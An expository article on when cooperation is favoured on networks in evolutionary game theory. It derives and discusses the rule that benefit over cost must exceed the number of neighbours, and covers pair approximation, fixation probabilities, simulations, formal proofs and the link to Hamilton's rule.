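# When cooperation can spread on a network: many neighbours, exposure to defectors, and the benefit-to-cost threshold

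## The game, the network and what it means for cooperation to be favoured

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how behaviours spread through a population when the success of a behaviour depends on what others do. Evolutionary graph theory is its branch that places the population on a network, where each member interacts only with its neighbours. The network can represent bacteria on a surface, animals in a territory or people who learn from their friends. Much of the work concerns cooperation, in the narrow sense of accepting a cost so that someone else gains. Helping puts cooperators at a disadvantage against those who don't help, yet cells, animals and people all cooperate. In the early 1990s, Martin Nowak and Robert May simulated players on a grid, where more successful players could replace their neighbours, and found that cooperators could survive, or even take over, for some payoffs.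 *Games on graphs* (Allen and Nowak, 2014) traces a long line of later research to that model.

The best-known rule for when cooperation can spread on a network comes from *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006). Selection favours cooperators if the benefit b divided by the cost c exceeds the number of neighbours, k. To use this rule, or any correction to it, one has to know which game the members play, how success in it turns into copies, and what "favours" means, since the technical sense is much weaker than the everyday one.

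### The donation game

Two players meet, and each decides whether to help the other. A cooperator pays c so that the other player gains b, with b > c > 0. A defector does nothing. Each player is therefore a donor once and a recipient once, which is how *Cooperation and the social brain hypothesis in primate social networks* (2023) introduces the game, and a player's payoff combines what she spends with what she receives:

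| Payoff to the row player | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c | −c |
| Defect | b | 0 |

When b = 5 and c = 1, a defector earns 5 against a cooperator and 0 against another defector. A cooperator earns 4 and −1 against the same opponents. Defection earns exactly c more in both cases, so it is the better choice whatever the opponent does. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, use the standard term for this, dominance. But two cooperators earn 4 each, while two defectors earn nothing. This conflict between the better individual choice and the better joint outcome makes the donation game a Prisoner's Dilemma.

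In a general Prisoner's Dilemma, the gain from defecting can depend on whether the other player cooperates or defects. In this game it is always c, so costs and benefits add up separately and one can work out any player's payoff by counting. The requirement that b exceed c matters because at b = c, help merely moves payoff from one player to the other, as *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) points out, and a population of cooperators would be no better off than a population of defectors.

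### Payoffs on a network

Each member of the population occupies one place in the network, and a tie joins two members who play the game with each other. A member's degree, k, is the number of its neighbours. On a regular network everyone has the same degree, such as 2 on a ring or 4 on a square grid where each member plays with those above, below, left and right. Most real networks are irregular but can be described by their mean degree, which may be large. Su, McAvoy and colleagues (2019) cite a contact network of French high-school students with a mean degree of 36 in *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions*.

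A cooperator must help all of its neighbours. If it has k neighbours, i of whom cooperate, its total payoff is bi − ck. A defector with j cooperating neighbours earns bj. With b = 5, c = 1 and k = 4, a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours earns 6. A defector in the same position would earn 10, but a defector with only one cooperating neighbour earns 5. Defection is dominant because it always earns a player more against the same neighbours, but this doesn't determine whether cooperators or defectors earn more across a network, where they may have different numbers of cooperating neighbours.

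Some models use an individual's total payoff over all neighbours, as Ohtsuki and colleagues do, and others use the average per neighbour, as in Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*. On a regular network the choice doesn't change how payoffs compare, because averaging divides them all by the same number of neighbours, k. The choice matters when individuals have different numbers of neighbours. With totals, a defector with many neighbours can receive benefits from more of them, while a cooperator with many neighbours bears the cost of helping more times.

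These formulas hold payoffs constant, with the same b and c on every tie and at every moment, whatever the players have done before. A fourth helper adds as much benefit as the first, and a pair who have helped each other for years play the same game as a pair who have only ever defected. Su and colleagues say that most earlier studies used a single, fixed game of this kind, and they give a counterexample in which herders who overgraze a common pasture have less to share the next season, so past behaviour changes the game itself. A member's earnings still rise and fall with the number of cooperators around it; only the cost and benefit of a single act of help are fixed.

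This simplification usually comes with two others. Players' strategies are unconditional, so they don't depend on a neighbour's past behaviour or reputation, and nobody retaliates. The network is also fixed, so a cooperator cannot cut ties with a neighbour who defects.

### How success turns into copies

Payoff affects evolution through fitness, a number that governs how readily a member's strategy spreads. The usual form is

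fitness = 1 + δ × payoff,

where the 1 is a baseline that everyone has regardless of the game, and δ, the intensity of selection, sets how much the game adds to it or takes away. With δ = 0.01, the cooperator who earned 6 has fitness 1.06 and the defector who earned 5 has 1.05. Notation varies. Ohtsuki and colleagues write 1 − w + w × payoff, which is the same thing up to a factor common to everybody, and other papers use an exponential that agrees with the linear form when δ is small.

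Reproduction can be genetic, with offspring inheriting a parent's genes for helping or not helping, or cultural, with people copying the behaviour of others who do well. The mathematics is the same for both. Traulsen and Hauert note that neither reading needs rational players, since copying a successful neighbour takes very little thought. Only the cultural reading depends on whether people actually copy in this way, and the models assume more about this than the data have established. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, remark that there had been little or no evidence of people imitating more successful opponents in repeated games of this sort.

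An update rule specifies whose strategy disappears and whose takes its place. Four of them recur in the literature:

- Death-birth updating: a random member dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the place, each with a chance proportional to its fitness.
- Imitation updating: a random member either keeps its own strategy or copies a neighbour's, with chances proportional to the fitness of each candidate, itself included.
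- Birth-death updating: a member reproduces with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour.
- Pairwise-comparison updating: a random member compares its payoff with that of one random neighbour and switches to the neighbour's strategy with a probability that rises with the neighbour's advantage.

The outcome of a single death-birth step is almost entirely chance, and payoffs shift the odds only slightly. Suppose the vacant place has four neighbours, one cooperator with fitness 1.06 and three defectors with fitness 1.05. The cooperator's strategy fills the place with probability 1.06 / (1.06 + 3 × 1.05), or about 0.252, compared with 0.25 without the game. This bias matters only because it recurs over a great many steps. Pairwise comparison is similarly noisy. In its common form, a member facing a neighbour with an equal payoff switches half the time,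 and it sometimes copies a neighbour with a lower payoff.

Death-birth updating can also be interpreted as social learning. In *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010) describe a person who decides at random to reconsider their strategy and then chooses one of their neighbours' strategies, giving more weight to the successful ones. Unlike in imitation updating, the person's own success does not affect the choice.

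### When selection favours cooperation

Without mutation, chance and selection eventually leave a finite population with only cooperators or only defectors, after which its composition no longer changes. The fixation probability of cooperation, ρC, is the chance that a single cooperator, placed at random among defectors, starts a lineage that takes over the population. ρD is the corresponding chance for a single defector among cooperators.

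The natural benchmark for judging whether ρC is high or low is the fixation probability when the game has no effect (δ = 0). "Cooperator" and "defector" are then only labels and don't affect who is copied. After enough time, every strategy in the population will trace back, through a chain of births or imitations, to just one of the N original members. The N members' chances of being that ancestor add up to 1, so a newcomer in a random place has a 1/N chance of taking over. On an irregular network some places are better starting points than others, but the average over all places is still 1/N, a general result that Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, credit to the mathematician Wes Maciejewski.

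Selection favours cooperation when ρC is above 1/N and ρD is below 1/N, the double condition that Allen and colleagues use. In a population of 100, 1/N is 1 per cent, so a network meets the condition if a lone cooperator takes over 1.1 per cent of the time and a lone defector 0.9 per cent. On that network, cooperation that starts with one person still dies out nearly 99 per cent of the time. Calling cooperation favoured therefore describes a bias in the odds and does not predict that it will spread from any particular person.

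Some papers, including Allen and Nowak's, instead test only whether ρC is greater than ρD. If newcomers of both kinds occasionally appear, the population spends more time in the all-cooperator state than in the all-defector state when ρC is larger. The two tests disagree for some games, because both strategies can have fixation probabilities above 1/N, or both below. In the donation game they agree when payoffs are averages and δ is small. Swapping the labels "cooperator" and "defector" reverses the signs of b and c and adds the same constant to everyone's payoff, so the game's small effect on ρC is matched by an equal and opposite effect on ρD.

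Most exact results in the field depend on weak selection, the limit in which δ approaches zero and the game changes reproductive or imitative success only slightly. One defence of this assumption is that it is realistic. Ohtsuki and colleagues argue that any one game is just one of many factors that contribute to fitness, and Nowak and colleagues add that people rarely have all their stakes in a single game. This is plausible for everyday favours, but less so for help on which someone's livelihood depends.

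The other defence of weak selection is that it makes the problem solvable. A network of N members has 2 to the power N possible arrangements of cooperators and defectors, and a direct calculation of ρC must track them all. Under weak selection, one can start from the well-understood case δ = 0 and calculate only the first small correction. McAvoy and Allen (2019), in *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection*, show that for a broad class of models the amount of computation then grows as a power of N rather than exponentially. However, the correction shows only whether a slight influence of the game raises or lowers ρC, and a strong influence could in principle have the opposite effect.

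### The fully mixed population

The reference case is an unstructured population, in which every member is equally likely to meet every other. As a network, it connects each of the N members to all the others, so each has k = N − 1 neighbours.

Let i of the N members be cooperators. Each cooperator has i − 1 other cooperators to receive help from, so its average payoff per meeting is b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c. Each defector can receive help from all i cooperators and averages bi/(N − 1). Subtracting one from the other, defectors are ahead by

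c + b/(N − 1).

The first term is the cost of helping. The second arises because a cooperator does not receive help from itself, and it shrinks as the population grows. With N = 100, b = 5, c = 1 and half the population cooperating, the average payoff is about 1.47 for cooperators and 2.53 for defectors.

Defectors earn more by the same margin whatever the number of cooperators, i, so there is no level at which cooperation could sustain itself. A larger b does not help, because defectors collect it too. On average the share of cooperators falls, and the mean payoff in the population falls with it, from b − c when everyone cooperates to zero when no one does. Cooperation can still occasionally spread by drift from a single cooperator to the whole population, but the probability is below 1/N.

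The result holds because, under full mixing, cooperators and defectors draw their partners from the same pool, except that nobody meets themselves. On a sparse network, they may draw from different pools, because offspring settle next to their parents and imitators sit next to the people they copied.

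## How each added neighbour exposes a cooperator to defectors

Cooperators on a sparse network therefore tend to have other cooperators around them, which gives them some protection from defectors. This protection stays the same however many neighbours they have, while the cost of cooperating grows with each one.

### One cooperator's accounts

A lone cooperator with k defecting neighbours has a payoff of −ck. With b = 5 and c = 1, it earns −4 if it has four neighbours and −100 if it has a hundred, while each neighbour earns 5 in both cases. At δ = 0.01, the cooperator with a hundred neighbours has a fitness of 1 − 0.01 × 100 = 0, so no neighbour would ever copy it. Whether selection is weak therefore depends on the number of neighbours as well as on δ, at least when payoffs are summed over all neighbours.

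If one neighbour becomes a cooperator, each of the two earns b − ck, which is 1 with four neighbours, −5 with ten and −95 with a hundred. A cooperator with i cooperating neighbours earns bi − ck, which is positive only if the cooperating share of its neighbours, i/k, exceeds c/b. In this example the break-even share is one in five. A cooperator with four neighbours exceeds this share with a single cooperating neighbour, but one with a hundred needs at least 21.

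A cooperator that breaks even still earns ck less than a defector with the same neighbours, so cooperators can earn as much as defectors only if they have more cooperating neighbours than defectors do. This difference in cooperating neighbours is usually called assortment.

Whether a cooperator's total cost is ck also depends on the kind of help it gives. *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* (2019) separates goods whose cost grows with the number of recipients from goods with a fixed cost, and draws the same distinction for benefits. If a donor divides a fixed volume of blood among its neighbours, an extra neighbour adds nothing to the cost but shrinks everyone's portion. On a regular network, this is equivalent to averaging payoffs over neighbours, which doesn't change how the payoffs rank. An extra neighbour takes nothing from the donor or the other recipients only when the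 cost is fixed and each recipient still gets the full benefit, as with a warning that everyone nearby can hear.

### How much assortment a network produces

Ohtsuki and colleagues used pair approximation to avoid tracking every possible arrangement of cooperators and defectors. The method follows only the frequency of cooperators, p, and the frequencies of ties between two cooperators, between two defectors, and between one of each. It estimates all larger patterns from these. In *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006) state the crucial assumption that a member two steps away has no direct influence. Once a neighbour's strategy is known, the strategies of that neighbour's other neighbours give no further information.

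Weak selection makes the calculation easier because births and deaths rearrange the ties quickly, while selection changes p very slowly. One can therefore hold p constant and work out the mix of ties the population would settle into if the game had no effect.

We can work out how each added neighbour exposes a cooperator to defectors by counting the ties between cooperators. Let qC be the chance that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates, and qD the chance that a defector's neighbour cooperates.

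- Suppose a defector dies and a cooperator's offspring fills the place. The newcomer has one cooperating neighbour for certain, its parent. Each of the other k − 1 neighbours cooperates with probability qD. On average the population gains 1 + (k − 1)qD ties between cooperators.
- Suppose a cooperator dies and a defector's offspring fills the place. The parent is a defector, and each of the other k − 1 neighbours cooperates with probability qC. On average the population loses (k − 1)qC ties between cooperators.

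Without selection both events are equally common, so the mix settles when the gains match the losses:

(k − 1)qC = 1 + (k − 1)qD, which means qC − qD = 1/(k − 1).

The 1 in this equation is the parent. Every tie between a cooperator and a defector also looks the same from either end, so p(1 − qC) must equal (1 − p)qD. Together the two conditions give

qC = p + (1 − p)/(k − 1)

qD = p(k − 2)/(k − 1).

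Under these formulas, it is as if one of every k − 1 neighbours of a cooperator were certain to cooperate and the other k − 2 were drawn at random from the whole population. For a defector, it is as if one were certain to defect and the rest were drawn at random. Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks*, interpret the result similarly, as adding one to the cooperators' count. They also extend it to members who interact in groups of three or more. If each member belongs to k groups, then across k − 1 of those groups a cooperator still has, on average, just one more cooperating neighbour than a defector.

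The amount of assortment does not depend on the details of the update rule either. Ohtsuki and Nowak obtained the same qC and qD for death-birth, birth-death and imitation updating, although the three rules differ in how much the assortment helps cooperators.

### Four, ten and a hundred neighbours

Suppose one member in ten cooperates, so p = 0.1. The table shows the average neighbourhood of a cooperator and a defector on networks of three different degrees. Two columns leave out the neighbour whose place has become vacant. That neighbour gave the same benefit to both members competing for the place, so only their k − 1 other neighbours can cause one to receive more than the other.

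| Neighbours, k | Defecting neighbours of a cooperator | Cooperators among a cooperator's k − 1 other neighbours | Cooperators among a defector's k − 1 other neighbours | Cost of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 4c |
| 10 | 8 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 10c |
| 100 | 89.1 | 10.8 | 9.8 | 100c |

In every row, a cooperator has one more cooperating neighbour than a defector has. With four neighbours, this is a large relative difference, since a defector hardly ever meets a cooperator. With a hundred, both have about ten cooperating neighbours, so the relative difference is small. The extra neighbour is worth b in each case, but the cost of cooperating rises from 4c to 100c.

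With b = 5 and c = 1, the average cooperator earns 4 on the network with four neighbours, breaks even with ten and loses about 45 with a hundred. The average defector earns about 1.3, 4.4 and 49.5 on the same networks. Each added neighbour has a one in ten chance of cooperating, so it brings an expected benefit of 0.5 to cooperators and defectors alike, but only a cooperator bears a cost of 1 for it. The rule that b/c must exceed k includes k because a cooperator bears this cost once per neighbour.

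These are averages, and some cooperators have more cooperating neighbours than others. Pair approximation treats a member's neighbours as independent draws, so we can calculate how many cooperators at least break even. With four neighbours, 87 per cent of them have the one cooperating neighbour they need. With ten neighbours, 62 per cent have the necessary two. With a hundred, only about one cooperator in 200 has the necessary 20. The mix in a large neighbourhood is usually close to that of the whole population, so few cooperators have enough cooperating neighbours to break even.

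The number of defecting neighbours determines whether a cooperator makes a loss, but not how far it trails the defectors. Suppose that 90 per cent of the population cooperates and k is still 100. A cooperator now has about 10 defecting neighbours instead of 89, and it earns about 350. The average defector earns about 445. Its lead is about 95, the same as when only 10 per cent cooperated. The size of the lead depends on how many neighbours a cooperator has to help, each at a cost, and on the benefit it gets from having one more cooperating neighbour than a defector has.

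As k increases, the gap of 1/(k − 1) shrinks towards zero, so cooperators and defectors have nearly the same mix of neighbours. Ohtsuki and Nowak show that the dynamics then approach those of a fully mixed population.

The accuracy of these figures depends on the network. Pair approximation is exact for an infinite network that branches like a tree and has no loops, so no two neighbours of a member are neighbours of each other. It works well on large networks in which everyone has k ties placed at random, because short loops are rare there. Allen and Nowak say the method is inexact in general, but note that its threshold for cooperation agrees with the results of later, exact methods. The calculation also only works when each member has at least three neighbours. At k = 2, as on a ring, the formula gives qC = 1, which would mean that no cooperator ever had a defecting neighbour, so the ring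 has to be calculated separately.

### A network with 36 neighbours each

People usually have more contacts than the four neighbours on a grid. Su and colleagues show how demanding the rule becomes using the French high-school network, where the mean is 36 neighbours, so an act of help would have to be worth at least 36 times its cost. They also mention university Facebook networks with means from 39 to well over 100. If one student in ten cooperated and everyone had 36 neighbours, the formulas above would give a cooperator between 31 and 32 defecting neighbours. About 12.6 per cent of a cooperator's neighbours would cooperate, compared with 9.7 per cent of a defector's.

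The number 36 comes from *Contact Patterns in a High School* (Mastrandrea, Fournet and Barrat, 2015). For one school week in December 2013, 327 students in nine classes at a lycée in Marseille wore chest badges that exchanged radio signals when two students faced each other within about a metre and a half. The badges recorded contacts in 20-second steps. Two students counted as neighbours if their badges registered each other at least once that week, which produced 5,818 ties.

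In 59 per cent of these ties, the two students spent less than two minutes together over the whole week. Only 4 per cent of the ties added up to more than an hour, or one or two per student. The researchers also asked the students to name their friends, and the resulting network had a mean degree of 6. Part of the difference from the contact network is due to missing answers, since only 135 students filled in the survey. But among the 134 students who appear in both networks, the mean was still 18 contacts and 6 friends.

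So the degree depends heavily on which ties involve helping. If students help everyone they run into, k is about 36. If they help only their friends, it may be closer to 6, and a cooperator in a population with p = 0.1 would have about 4.3 defecting neighbours. Ohtsuki and colleagues had suggested that the effective number of neighbours could be small in many social networks because few of a person's connections are strong. The badge data support the claim that few connections are strong, but time spent face to face is only a rough guide to who helps whom or who copies whom.

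The school's contact network also differs from the tree-like network that pair approximation assumes. On average, about half of the possible ties among a student's contacts were present, compared with about 11 per cent in a random network of the same size. More than 90 per cent of recorded contacts were between students in the same class. The figures of 31 to 32 defectors and 12.6 per cent are therefore better read as an illustration of what a degree of 36 implies than as an estimate for this school.

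### Two meanings of "dense"

People call a network dense when its members have many neighbours or when a large share of all possible ties is present. Network researchers define density as this share. With E ties among N members, it is 2E/(N(N − 1)), or the mean degree divided by N − 1. *Estimating the epidemic risk using non-uniformly sampled contact data* (2017) puts the density of the high-school network at about 0.11. Students there have many neighbours, but on average these are only about a ninth of the other students.

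Networks with similar mean numbers of neighbours can have very different densities. The same study includes a contact network from an organisation with several departments, which has 4,274 ties and a density of about 0.18. These figures imply a mean of roughly 39 neighbours, close to the school's 36, but the density is more than 50% higher. In a town of 100,000 people with 36 neighbours each, the density would be 0.00036. Pair approximation gives the same assortment for all networks of the same degree, because N does not appear in the formulas for qC and qD.

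Ignoring population size is safe only while the population, N, is much larger than the number of neighbours, k. In a team of ten where everyone deals with everyone else, each member has only nine neighbours, but the density is 1. If five of the ten cooperate, a cooperator has four cooperating neighbours and a defector has five. The defector has the advantage, but the formula for k = 9 would give it to the cooperator. The formula therefore needs a correction for population size in small groups, even when nobody has many neighbours.

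## Where the rule "benefit over cost must exceed the number of neighbours" comes from

In a large population that correction is negligible, and the rule b/c > k follows because a cooperator has, on average, one more cooperating neighbour than a defector does, and because under death-birth updating the members who compete with each other are all neighbours of the one who has just died.

### The contest for a vacant place

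Suppose that a member of a large regular network dies, and that a cooperator and a defector among its neighbours compete for the place. Each of them has k − 1 other neighbours. On average (k − 1)qC of the cooperator's other neighbours cooperate, compared with (k − 1)qD of the defector's. Leaving out what they received from the dead neighbour, their payoffs are

cooperator: b(k − 1)qC − ck

defector: b(k − 1)qD

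The dead neighbour treated both candidates alike, so its help cancels out. The cooperator's cost of helping it does not, which is why the cooperator pays ck rather than c(k − 1). Since (k − 1)(qC − qD) = 1, the cooperator's lead over the defector is

b − ck,

which is positive when b/c > k. Ohtsuki and colleagues give this argument as the intuition behind their rule.

Suppose b = 5, c = 1 and one member in ten cooperates. On a network where everyone has four neighbours, a cooperator earns 5 × 1.2 − 4 = 2 from this count and a competing defector earns 5 × 0.2 = 1. With ten neighbours each, the cooperator earns −1 and the defector 4. The cooperator's lead is therefore 1 with four neighbours and −5 with ten, which equals b − ck in both cases.

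The rule is slightly stricter than a comparison of average payoffs would suggest, because rivals share a neighbour. Counting all k neighbours, the average cooperator has k/(k − 1) more cooperating neighbours than the average defector, or slightly more than one, so it earns more when b/c exceeds k − 1. With four neighbours, b = 3.5 and c = 1, the average cooperator earns about 0.67 more than the average defector. But a cooperator competing with a defector for a place earns 0.5 less than its rival, so selection works against cooperation.

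On a ring, where k = 2, the rule can be derived by hand. The descendants of a single cooperator always form an unbroken row, so only the two ends matter. Suppose the last cooperator in a long row dies. The candidates to replace it are the next cooperator in, which has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2b − 2c, and the first defector outside, which has one and earns b. If the first defector dies instead, the candidates are the last cooperator, which earns b − 2c, and the second defector, which earns nothing. In both cases the cooperator's payoff is higher by b − 2c, so the row tends to grow when b/c > 2.

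### From a payoff lead to a fixation probability

A lead in the average contest does not by itself show that a lone cooperator takes over more than 1/N of the time. To find out whether it does, Ohtsuki and colleagues describe the population by just two numbers, the share of cooperators p and the local density qC, and calculate the expected change in each over a single death-birth step.

The expected change in p is proportional to δ, while part of the expected change in qC does not depend on δ. Under weak selection, qC therefore soon settles at the value found earlier, p + (1 − p)/(k − 1), and then changes only with p, so only p needs to be tracked.

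In a large population p moves in tiny random steps of 1/N, and one can treat its path as a diffusion, a standard approximation in population genetics that requires only the mean and variance of the change per step. For the donation game these are

mean: δ × (k − 2)/((k − 1)N) × p(1 − p)(b − ck)

variance: 2(k − 2)/((k − 1)N²) × p(1 − p)

The lead b − ck has reappeared in the mean. Now let φ(p) be the probability that cooperators eventually take over when their current share is p. This probability must equal its own average after one more step, which gives the equation

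mean × φ′ + ½ × variance × φ″ = 0,

with φ(0) = 0 and φ(1) = 1. Most of the factors cancel, leaving φ″ = −δN(b − ck)φ′. Without the game the solution is φ(p) = p, the neutral benchmark. For small δ it is approximately

φ(p) = p + ½δN(b − ck) × p(1 − p).

A single cooperator starts at p = 1/N, so in a large population

ρC ≈ 1/N + ½δ(b − ck)

ρD ≈ 1/N − ½δ(b − ck).

Both halves of the definition of "favoured" therefore hold when b/c > k, and both fail when b/c < k.

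In a population of 1,000 with δ = 0.0001, b = 5 and c = 1, a lone cooperator with four neighbours has about a 0.00105 probability of taking over, compared with 0.001 without selection. With ten neighbours, the probability is about 0.00075. The approximation holds only when |δN(b − ck)| is well below 1, so larger populations require weaker selection.

The cooperator's lead does not depend on p, so selection pushes in the same direction whether cooperators are rare or common. This is a special feature of the donation game. In games where the gain from defecting depends on what the other player does, selection can change direction as a strategy spreads, and a new strategy's chance of taking over then depends on how selection acts at every stage from one member to all N.

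### How well the rule matched simulations

Since the derivation assumes a network without loops and a population much larger than k, Ohtsuki and colleagues also simulated death-birth updating on five types of network:

- rings on which each member plays with its k/2 nearest neighbours on either side;
- triangular, hexagonal and square lattices;
- random regular networks;
- random networks in which k is only the average number of neighbours;
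- scale-free networks, in which a few members have very many neighbours and most have few.

The networks had 100 or 500 members and average degrees from 2 to 10, and the selection strength was 0.01. Each run started with one cooperator in a random place and ended when cooperators had died out or taken over. The researchers made a million runs for each data point and generated a new network every thousand runs, so that one unusual network could not distort the result. In a population of 100, a million runs at the neutral rate produce about 10,000 takeovers, which keeps the random error to about 1 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent in a population of 500.

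On all five types, the fixation probability of cooperators rose above 1/N close to the point where b/c equals k. Cooperation required b/c to exceed k, but exceeding k was not always enough. The fit was worst on the random and scale-free networks with an average of ten neighbours, and it improved when the population grew from 100 to 500. Both patterns make sense, since the derivation assumes equal degrees and a large population, and ten neighbours are a tenth of a population of 100. Scale-free networks fitted slightly less well than random ones, which the researchers attribute to the greater variation in their degrees.

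So anyone who applies the simple rule to a small or uneven network is more likely to conclude that cooperation is favoured when it isn't than to make the opposite mistake. The simulations also only went up to ten neighbours, well below the 36 of the French high-school network.

### Why an earlier model gave a different threshold

Biologists had been arguing for some time about whether altruism can evolve in populations whose members don't move far. Van Baalen and Rand (1998), in *The Unit of Selection in Viscous Populations and the Evolution of Altruism*, noted that limited dispersal protects altruists from non-altruists but also makes it harder for altruism to spread. In their model some places on the network are empty, and births, deaths and migrations occur as separate events. Ohtsuki and colleagues show that it implies a condition for a few cooperators to invade a population of defectors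 when nobody migrates:

b/c > k²/(k − 1).

The right-hand side equals k + 1 + 1/(k − 1), so it is always slightly more than k + 1. It is about 5.3 with four neighbours and about 11.1 with ten.

Ohtsuki and colleagues attribute the difference to what the two conditions measure. An invasion condition determines whether rare cooperators tend to become more common, while a fixation probability covers the whole process, from the first cooperator to the death of the last defector. The two can disagree when selection favours cooperators at some frequencies and defectors at others.

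But this can explain only part of the difference. In the death-birth model, selection in the donation game favours the same strategy at every frequency, so rare cooperators tend to increase under exactly the condition that lifts their fixation probability above 1/N. An invasion criterion applied to that model would therefore also give k as the threshold. The rest of the difference presumably comes from how the 1998 model handles births, deaths and empty places. For networks where a neighbour's offspring immediately fills each vacancy, k is the relevant threshold.

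### What mathematicians have proved

Pair approximation and the diffusion equation made the rule plausible but did not prove it. The first proofs covered large rings, where Ohtsuki and Nowak could calculate the fixation probabilities exactly. Chen (2013), in *Sharp Benefit-to-Cost Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation on Regular Graphs*, extended the result to all large regular networks. For any k, b and c, selection favours cooperation on every large enough connected network of degree k if b/c > k, and opposes it if b/c < k.

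Chen's theorem also covers any number n of cooperators placed at random at the start, and compares their chance of taking over with the neutral value n/N. In large populations, Chen's formula for this chance becomes the same as the diffusion calculation's φ(p), with p = n/N, so the heuristic method got both the probabilities and the threshold right. But the proof requires δ to approach zero on a given network. How small δ must be depends on the network, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a fixed δ as the population grows.

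It is surprising that the rule survives on networks full of triangles, because pair approximation assumes there are no loops. A proof by Allen and Nowak for networks that look the same from every member's place shows why. Under death-birth updating a cooperator competes with its neighbours' neighbours, so selection favours cooperation if a cooperator earns more, on average, than a member two random steps away. Let s(n) be the chance that someone n random steps from a cooperator also cooperates. With payoffs averaged over neighbours, the cooperator earns −c + b × s(1) and the member two steps away earns −c × s(2) + b × s(3). The condition is therefore

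b(s(1) − s(3)) > c(1 − s(2)).

The remaining task is to find how quickly s falls as the walk gets longer. Take two different members at the ends of a random walk. The younger got its strategy from a parent in a neighbouring place, so the two match if the older one matches that parent, who is one step further away from it along the walk. In a large population, adding a step to the walk makes almost no difference to s unless the walk had returned to its starting point, where the match was certain. A walk of no steps is always at its starting point, a walk of one step never is, and a walk of two steps is there with probability 1/k, because one of the neighbour's k ties leads back. So if s falls by x over the first step, it hardly changes over the second and falls by x/k over the third. The condition becomes b × x/k > c × x, or b/c > k.

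On a regular network, a random walk returns to its start in two steps with probability 1/k, however many loops the network has. Triangles affect only longer walks. So high clustering, as among the French students, is not in itself a reason to reject the rule when the population is large and selection is weak. Unequal numbers of neighbours are a more serious problem, because neither proof covers them.

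Cox, Durrett and Perkins (2011), in *Voter Model Perturbations and Reaction Diffusion Equations*, had earlier proved the rule for infinite lattices of three or more dimensions. They treat the game as a small disturbance of the voter model, in which members copy random neighbours regardless of payoff. Seen from far enough away, the local share of cooperators, u, follows an equation that combines diffusion through space with a growth term,

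(b − ck) × h × u(1 − u),

where h is the chance that two random walks starting from neighbouring places never meet. On the branching network that pair approximation assumes, this chance works out at (k − 2)/(k − 1), the same factor that appeared in the mean above. If b/c > k, the growth term is positive wherever both strategies are present, and cooperation spreads outwards.

An infinite population never reaches fixation, so Cox and colleagues prove a different result. If b/c > k, selection is weak enough and there are infinitely many cooperators at the start, then with probability 1 any finite region eventually contains only cooperators and stays that way. If b/c < k, defectors take over in the same sense. The theorem doesn't give a single cooperator's chances of success. It also doesn't apply to an infinite square grid, because in two dimensions the two random walks are certain to meet and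 h is zero. Chen's theorem covers a large square grid whose opposite edges join up, because that grid is finite and regular.

### The likeness to Hamilton's rule

Evolutionary biologists already had a rule of the same form. In the 1960s William Hamilton showed that selection can favour helping a relative if b/c exceeds 1/r, where r is their genetic relatedness, such as ½ for full siblings and ¼ for half-siblings. Ohtsuki and colleagues noted at the end of their paper that their rule has 1/k in place of r, and they interpret the number of neighbours, k, as an inverse measure of social relatedness. On a grid where everyone has four neighbours, the benefit-to-cost threshold for helping a neighbour would then be the same as for helping a half-sibling.

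Several theorists replied that the rule was an example of kin selection, the process Hamilton had described. They used inclusive fitness, which adds up the effects of an act on everyone's reproduction, including the actor's, and weights each effect by relatedness to the actor. In 2007, Lehmann, Keller and Sumpter rejected the idea that networks offer a new route to cooperation in *The evolution of helping and harming on graphs*. Offspring settle next to their parents, so neighbours tend to be relatives. "Relative" here means someone more likely than a random member of the population to have inherited the same strategy from a recent common ancestor. This definition applies to copied behaviour as well as to genes.

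Lehmann and colleagues recover b/c > k for large populations and show that it depends on a second condition, overlapping generations. Death-birth updating replaces one member at a time, so offspring live alongside their parents and can exchange help with them. If every adult died at each step, the extra competition between relatives would exactly cancel the benefit of helping them. On an infinite ring where each adult survives a step with probability s, the condition is

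b/c > 1 + 1/√s.

When nearly everyone survives, this gives the usual threshold of 2. The threshold rises to 3 when a quarter survive and to 11 when one in a hundred do, even though everyone still has two neighbours.

*Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph* (Taylor, Day and Wild, 2007) gives 1/k a concrete meaning. It covers networks on which any two members could swap places without changing the pattern of ties. In a large population, selection favours helping when b × d > c, where d is the chance that the helper's next offspring will take the recipient's place. If members help all k neighbours and their offspring are equally likely to replace any of them, d is 1/k. The formula also applies when help and reproduction follow different ties. If members help only those whose places their offspring can never take, d is 0 and no benefit is large enough for selection to favour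 helping.

So the number that matters is a chance of replacement, which need not equal relatedness. Grafen makes this point for the ring in *An inclusive fitness analysis of altruism on a cyclical network*. He agrees that the result belongs to inclusive-fitness theory but rejects the comparison of 1/k with r. On a ring of N members, the relatedness between neighbours is (N − 5)/(N + 1), which is about 0.94 for N = 100 and approaches 1 as the ring grows, whereas 1/k is always ½.

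Grafen finds the source of the ½ by converting payoffs into offspring. A vacant place on a ring has two candidates, and a small payoff advantage raises a candidate's chance of winning by a quarter of that advantage. Because the population has a fixed size, every gain is somebody else's loss. In a large ring relatedness falls by nearly the same amount, x, with each step away from the helper:

| Who is affected | Effect on expected offspring | Relatedness to the helper |
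|---|---|---|
| The helper | −c | 1 |
| Each neighbour | +b/4 | 1 − x |
| Each member two steps away | +c/2 | 1 − 2x |
| Each member three steps away | −b/4 | 1 − 3x |

Multiplying each effect by relatedness and summing over the two members at each distance gives x(b − 2c), so selection favours helping when b/c > 2. The benefit counts for half as much as the cost because each neighbour competes for two places. If the vacant place is the helper's own, the neighbour's rival is the helper's other neighbour, who received the same help and is just as closely related. The benefit therefore makes a difference only when the neighbour competes for the place on its far side.

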